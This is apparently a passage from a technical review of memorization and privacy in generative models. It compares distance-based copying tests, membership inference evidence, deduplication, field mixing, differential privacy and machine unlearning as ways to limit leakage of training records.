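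No chance rate of this kind can reach 98%, so the Wilt result must have another explanation. The formula rescales the numerical distances by subtracting the smallest one, but it is unclear which set of distances this minimum is taken from. If it is taken separately for each generated row, the numerically nearest training row always has a rescaled distance of 0. On a table like Wilt, where nearly every row has the same class and the other columns are numerical, the ratio would then be 0 for almost any output.

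Neither problem would undo the finding that targeted removal lowered the ratio on Adult more than random removal did, because both were measured with the same test. But the percentages may greatly overstate how much the model copies. Deleting rows also changes the spacing of the remaining rows, which changes the chance rate, so part of the drop from 31% to 19% could come from the changed table rather than from the model copying less.

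To settle whether the distance-ratio test is detecting copying, a researcher can run it on real rows that the model never trained on, as if the model had generated them. This takes little extra work. If the test flags 30% of those rows, flagging 31% of the generated rows is no sign of copying. The researcher has to repeat the check against each reduced table.

The number of rows also affects tests that compare distances to training and held-out data. *Denoising diffusion networks for normative modeling in neuroimaging* (2026) notes that the nearest training record tends to be closer because the training set is usually larger. With four times as many training rows as held-out ones, an ideal generator would score about 80% on the DCR measure. *CoRTeC* (2026), a method for releasing synthetic tables, avoids this on Adult by comparing the 6,513 held-out rows with 6,513 randomly chosen training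 rows.

Majhi and Bagchi (2026), in *The Null Is the Hard Part*, turn the idea into a formal test for image generators. They measure how much more the generated images resemble the training images than the held-out ones, then shuffle the "training" and "held-out" labels at random and measure again. After 199 shuffles, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{\text{shuffles that score at least as high as the real labels}\}}{200}$$

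If a model copies nothing, its results should not systematically favor the real labels over the shuffled ones, provided the held-out images are a random split of the same pool.

A simple simulation shows what goes wrong without the shuffling. The real records follow a ten-dimensional bell curve, and a "model" that has never seen any of them samples from a slightly narrower one. Its samples fall near the middle of the distribution, so they are close to every real record. An established test for data copying wrongly reports copying at almost ten standard deviations, while the shuffling test finds no evidence of it (p = 0.91). The established test also reported copying for 10 of 24 real generators that reproduced essentially nothing. A count limited to near-duplicates, combined with the shuffling, reported copying for none of the 24 and still detected all four generators that did copy.

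### Passing a distance test is weak evidence of privacy

Adult's DCR score of about 50% is little evidence that any particular person is protected. *Systematic Assessment of Tabular Data Synthesis* (2024) criticizes DCR for averaging over records, because privacy has to hold even in the worst case. The paper adds that DCR overstates the risk where real records naturally cluster.

In *The DCR Delusion*, Yao, Krčo and colleagues (2025) tested how much leakage such measures miss. They generated tables with several methods, checked whether the tables passed a standard distance test, and then ran membership inference attacks. A table passes the distance test if its closest rows are no closer to the training data than held-out rows are.

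All the tables generated with TabDDPM passed, but an attack that used only the generated data still identified more than 5% of the training records on most tables with no false alarms. An attack with access to the model identified more than 20%. Each test had only 200 non-members, so "no false alarms" means a false-positive rate below about 1% rather than exactly zero, but the leak is still serious.

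They also attacked each of 1,000 Adult records using another generator, BayNet. The attack had an AUC of at least 0.6 for 200 of the records, including 54 with an AUC of at least 0.8, even though every generated table passed the distance test.

For example, only one person in Adult has "Holland-Netherlands" as native country. The value appeared in 92% of the tables CTGAN generated after training with that person's row, and in none of the tables it generated after training without it. Anyone who sees the value in the output can conclude that the person was in the training data. Yet the generated rows with that value weren't the closest to the person's real row, because one field out of 15 has little influence on the distance.

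This matters for targeted removal because a replica count uses the same kind of distance. The generated rows that reveal this person would mostly count as replicas of other people's rows, if they counted at all, so this person's row could rank low and stay in the table.

Attacks also have limits as evidence. *An Energy-Driven Framework for Privacy-Aware Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) notes that an attack result near random guessing applies only to the attacks and candidate records tested. Copying also depends on the prompt. *Finding Dori* (Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues, 2026) tested two methods that remove copied images from Stable Diffusion v1.4 by deleting some of the model's weights. With the original prompts, the model still reproduced 20% of the images after one method and none after the other. When the researchers optimized the numerical input that normally encodes a prompt,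 the model reproduced 99% and 72%, respectively. The same procedure recovered no images that the model hadn't memorized. The copied images had been in the training data, as is every record that remains after a targeted removal.

### Deduplication

Removing duplicates is the oldest of the alternatives, and developers can do it before training a model. It works because models copy repeated records far more often than unique ones. Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022), in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, found that models generated a sequence appearing ten times in the training data about 1,000 times as often as one appearing once. Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2022), in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, reported that models trained on deduplicated text generated memorized text about a tenth as often.

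Deduplication had a weaker effect on a small image dataset. In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023), Carlini, Hayes and colleagues generated about a million images from a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10 and found copies of 1,280 training images. After they removed 5,275 duplicates, about a tenth of the data, and retrained, they found copies of 986, a 23% reduction. Like many of the deletion experiments, this one did not test the effect of removing the same number of images at random.

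Stable Diffusion 2 still copies templates, which are layouts shared by many images that differ in their details, even though its developers removed duplicates from its training data. Majhi and Bagchi confirmed no copying when they compared its output with the single training image they had recovered for each prompt. But 1,184 of the 1,576 generated images copied some image in the researchers' collection, and an audit by template picked out 189 of 197 prompts. Like deduplication, deleting individual images would fail here because the model would still learn the layout from the remaining images that share it.

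Dutt, Bohdal and colleagues (2024) say in *MemControl* that medical scans can't be deduplicated because the images are all so similar. In tables, by contrast, two identical rows may belong to two different people, and deleting one would then remove a real person from the data.

Deduplication is a better first step than targeted removal for web text, code and chat logs, because it needs no scores and loses little information. The two also work well together, since counting replicas requires data without duplicates anyway. *Learning ω-Powered Conditional Distributions with Importance-Weighted Flow Matching* (2026) also removes duplicates before testing an image model for copying. However, deduplication leaves the remaining copy more exposed to membership inference.

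### Mixing fields between rows

TabCutMix keeps every row but gives the model new combinations of their fields. It picks two training rows of the same class, $x_A$ and $x_B$, and builds a new row

$$\tilde{x} = m \odot x_A + (1 - m) \odot x_B$$

where $m$ is a list of zeros and ones, one for each field, and $\odot$ multiplies field by field. The method first draws a number $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 at random, and each field then comes from $x_A$ with probability $\lambda$.

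Mixing can produce combinations that make no sense. The Adult dataset stores education twice, as "HS-grad" and as the number 9, and mixing can pair "HS-grad" with the number for a doctorate. TabCutMixPlus, a later version, groups strongly correlated columns and always swaps them together.

The table shows how much each method lowered TabDDPM's memorization ratio relative to the model trained on the full data. DynamicCut only deletes records, and DynamicCutMix combines this deletion with TabCutMix.

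| Method | Default | Shoppers | Adult |
|---|---|---|---|
| DynamicCut | 3.3% | 6.7% | 13.6% |
| TabCutMix | 13.3% | 18.5% | 11.2% |
| TabCutMixPlus | 6.9% | 9.1% | 15.8% |
| DynamicCutMix | 18.3% | 22.7% | 15.3% |

Mixing did better than deletion by early scores on two of the three tables, without deleting any rows. Combining mixing with deletion did best on the same two. Across Fang and colleagues' three tables and three models, one of the mixing methods without deletion gave a lower ratio than the combination in four of nine cases, although they write that the combination always gives the lowest. None of these methods matched the 38% that deletion by replica count achieved on Adult.

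The test compares the output only with the real rows, so a perfect copy of a mixed row may not count as a replica, even if most of its fields come from one person. Mixing also does not protect the person from the Netherlands, whose unusual country would appear in more rows.

TabCutMix makes sense when a table is small or when removing rows would leave too few from rare groups, but it doesn't help someone who wants their record removed from the model. On the Default dataset, it kept individual columns closer to the real data than DynamicCut did (a score of 97.3 against 93.4), but it lost more variety (38.7 against 42.6).

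### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is the only one of these protections that bounds the risk for everyone in the data. A training procedure $A$ has the property if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record, and any set $S$ of possible results,

$$\Pr[A(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[A(D') \in S] + \delta$$

Differential privacy makes any training result almost as likely without a given person's record as with it. A smaller $\varepsilon$ means stronger protection, and $\delta$ is a tiny allowance for failure. The usual training method limits how much any one record can change the parameters in each step, then adds random noise.

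The definition implies that no membership inference attack, existing or future, can have a true-positive rate above $e^{\varepsilon}$ times its false-positive rate, plus $\delta$. At $\varepsilon = 2$, an attack with a false-positive rate of 0.01% can identify at most about 0.07% of the members. LiRA identified 1.5% at that false-positive rate on CIFAR-10, which would be impossible at $\varepsilon = 5$ or below if $\delta$ is negligible.

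At $\varepsilon = 10$, the multiplier is about 22,000, which puts the limit at this false-positive rate above 100%, so the guarantee rules nothing out. Such a model may still be safe in practice. *Aim High, Stay Private* (2025) generated synthetic health data at $\varepsilon = 10$, attacked the eight records it considered easiest to link to a person, and found no meaningful risk. But this evidence comes from one attack on eight records, and a developer could collect the same kind of evidence after a targeted removal.

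The protection weakens for groups of records. If a person contributes $k$ records, the multiplier is $e^{k\varepsilon}$ instead of $e^{\varepsilon}$, so ten records at $\varepsilon = 1$ get no more protection than one at $\varepsilon = 10$. This is a limitation for emails and chat logs, where one phone number can appear in many sequences.

Differential privacy lowers model quality. Google trained VaultGemma (2025), a language model with a billion parameters, from scratch with $\varepsilon \le 2$ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. Google found no detectable memorization with prefixes of 50 tokens, but put the model's usefulness at about the level of ordinary models from five years earlier. In Borkar and colleagues' experiments, deleting records raised perplexity by at most 1.6%, but they were fine-tuning a pretrained model, which is a much easier setting.

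Part of this loss is unavoidable. If a rare type of case has only one record in the data, a differentially private model can't learn much from it, because its output must be nearly the same without that record. Targeted removal may delete the same record, but the model can still learn from the other rare records.

Differential privacy is the better choice when a developer wants to publish data or a model and must give everyone in the data a privacy guarantee. If the developer combines it with targeted removal by scoring the records with an ordinary model, deleting the top 10% and then training with noise, the guarantee covers only the training. One person's record can change which others the developer deletes, and no noise is added to hide that effect. To cover the whole procedure, the scoring must also be differentially private.

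### Unlearning

Unlearning methods change an existing model so that it behaves as if it had never trained on certain records. They exist because retraining can take too much compute. Retraining a large language or image model for each deletion request is not feasible, but TabDDPM trains on Adult in about an hour, so there is little reason to avoid retraining in that case.

The drawback of unlearning is that the model did train on the record, and the memory can come back. In *Mitigating Sequential Reappearance in Diffusion Data-Point Unlearning*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) made a diffusion model unlearn 300 celebrity photographs, about 1% of its training data, one after another. They checked each photograph right after it was unlearned and again at the end. They counted a photograph as having reappeared if the model passed the first check but closely reproduced the photograph at the second.

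| Method | Forgotten photographs that reappeared | FID (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| LASTING | 3.1% | 23.1 |
| SISS | 7.9% | 21.8 |
| Forward KL-constrained | 19.1% | 33.4 |
| ReTrack | 49.8% | 28.3 |
| Prompt-Free | 52.3% | 21.9 |
| EraseDiff | 53.9% | 135.0 |

With three of the methods, later deletions brought back about half of the forgotten photographs, though nobody had shown them to the model again. LASTING, the researchers' own method, does much better by also suppressing slightly altered versions of each photograph for which the model still has a low loss. Even so, 3% of 300 people is about nine people who had reason to think they had been removed.

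A model retrained from scratch can't recover the deleted record in this way, because it was never trained on it. Deletion is therefore the stronger response to a particular person's request wherever retraining is affordable. Unlearning is more useful for text that a language model learned before fine-tuning, which deletion from the fine-tuning data can't remove. A developer could also use unlearning as a stopgap until the next full retraining leaves the records out for good.

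Unlearning doesn't protect the remaining records either. Chourasia and Shah prove that deleted records are private only if the existing ones are, so their own algorithm trains with noise, much as differentially private training does. They also show that methods which store partial computations to save time can leak deleted information over a series of releases.
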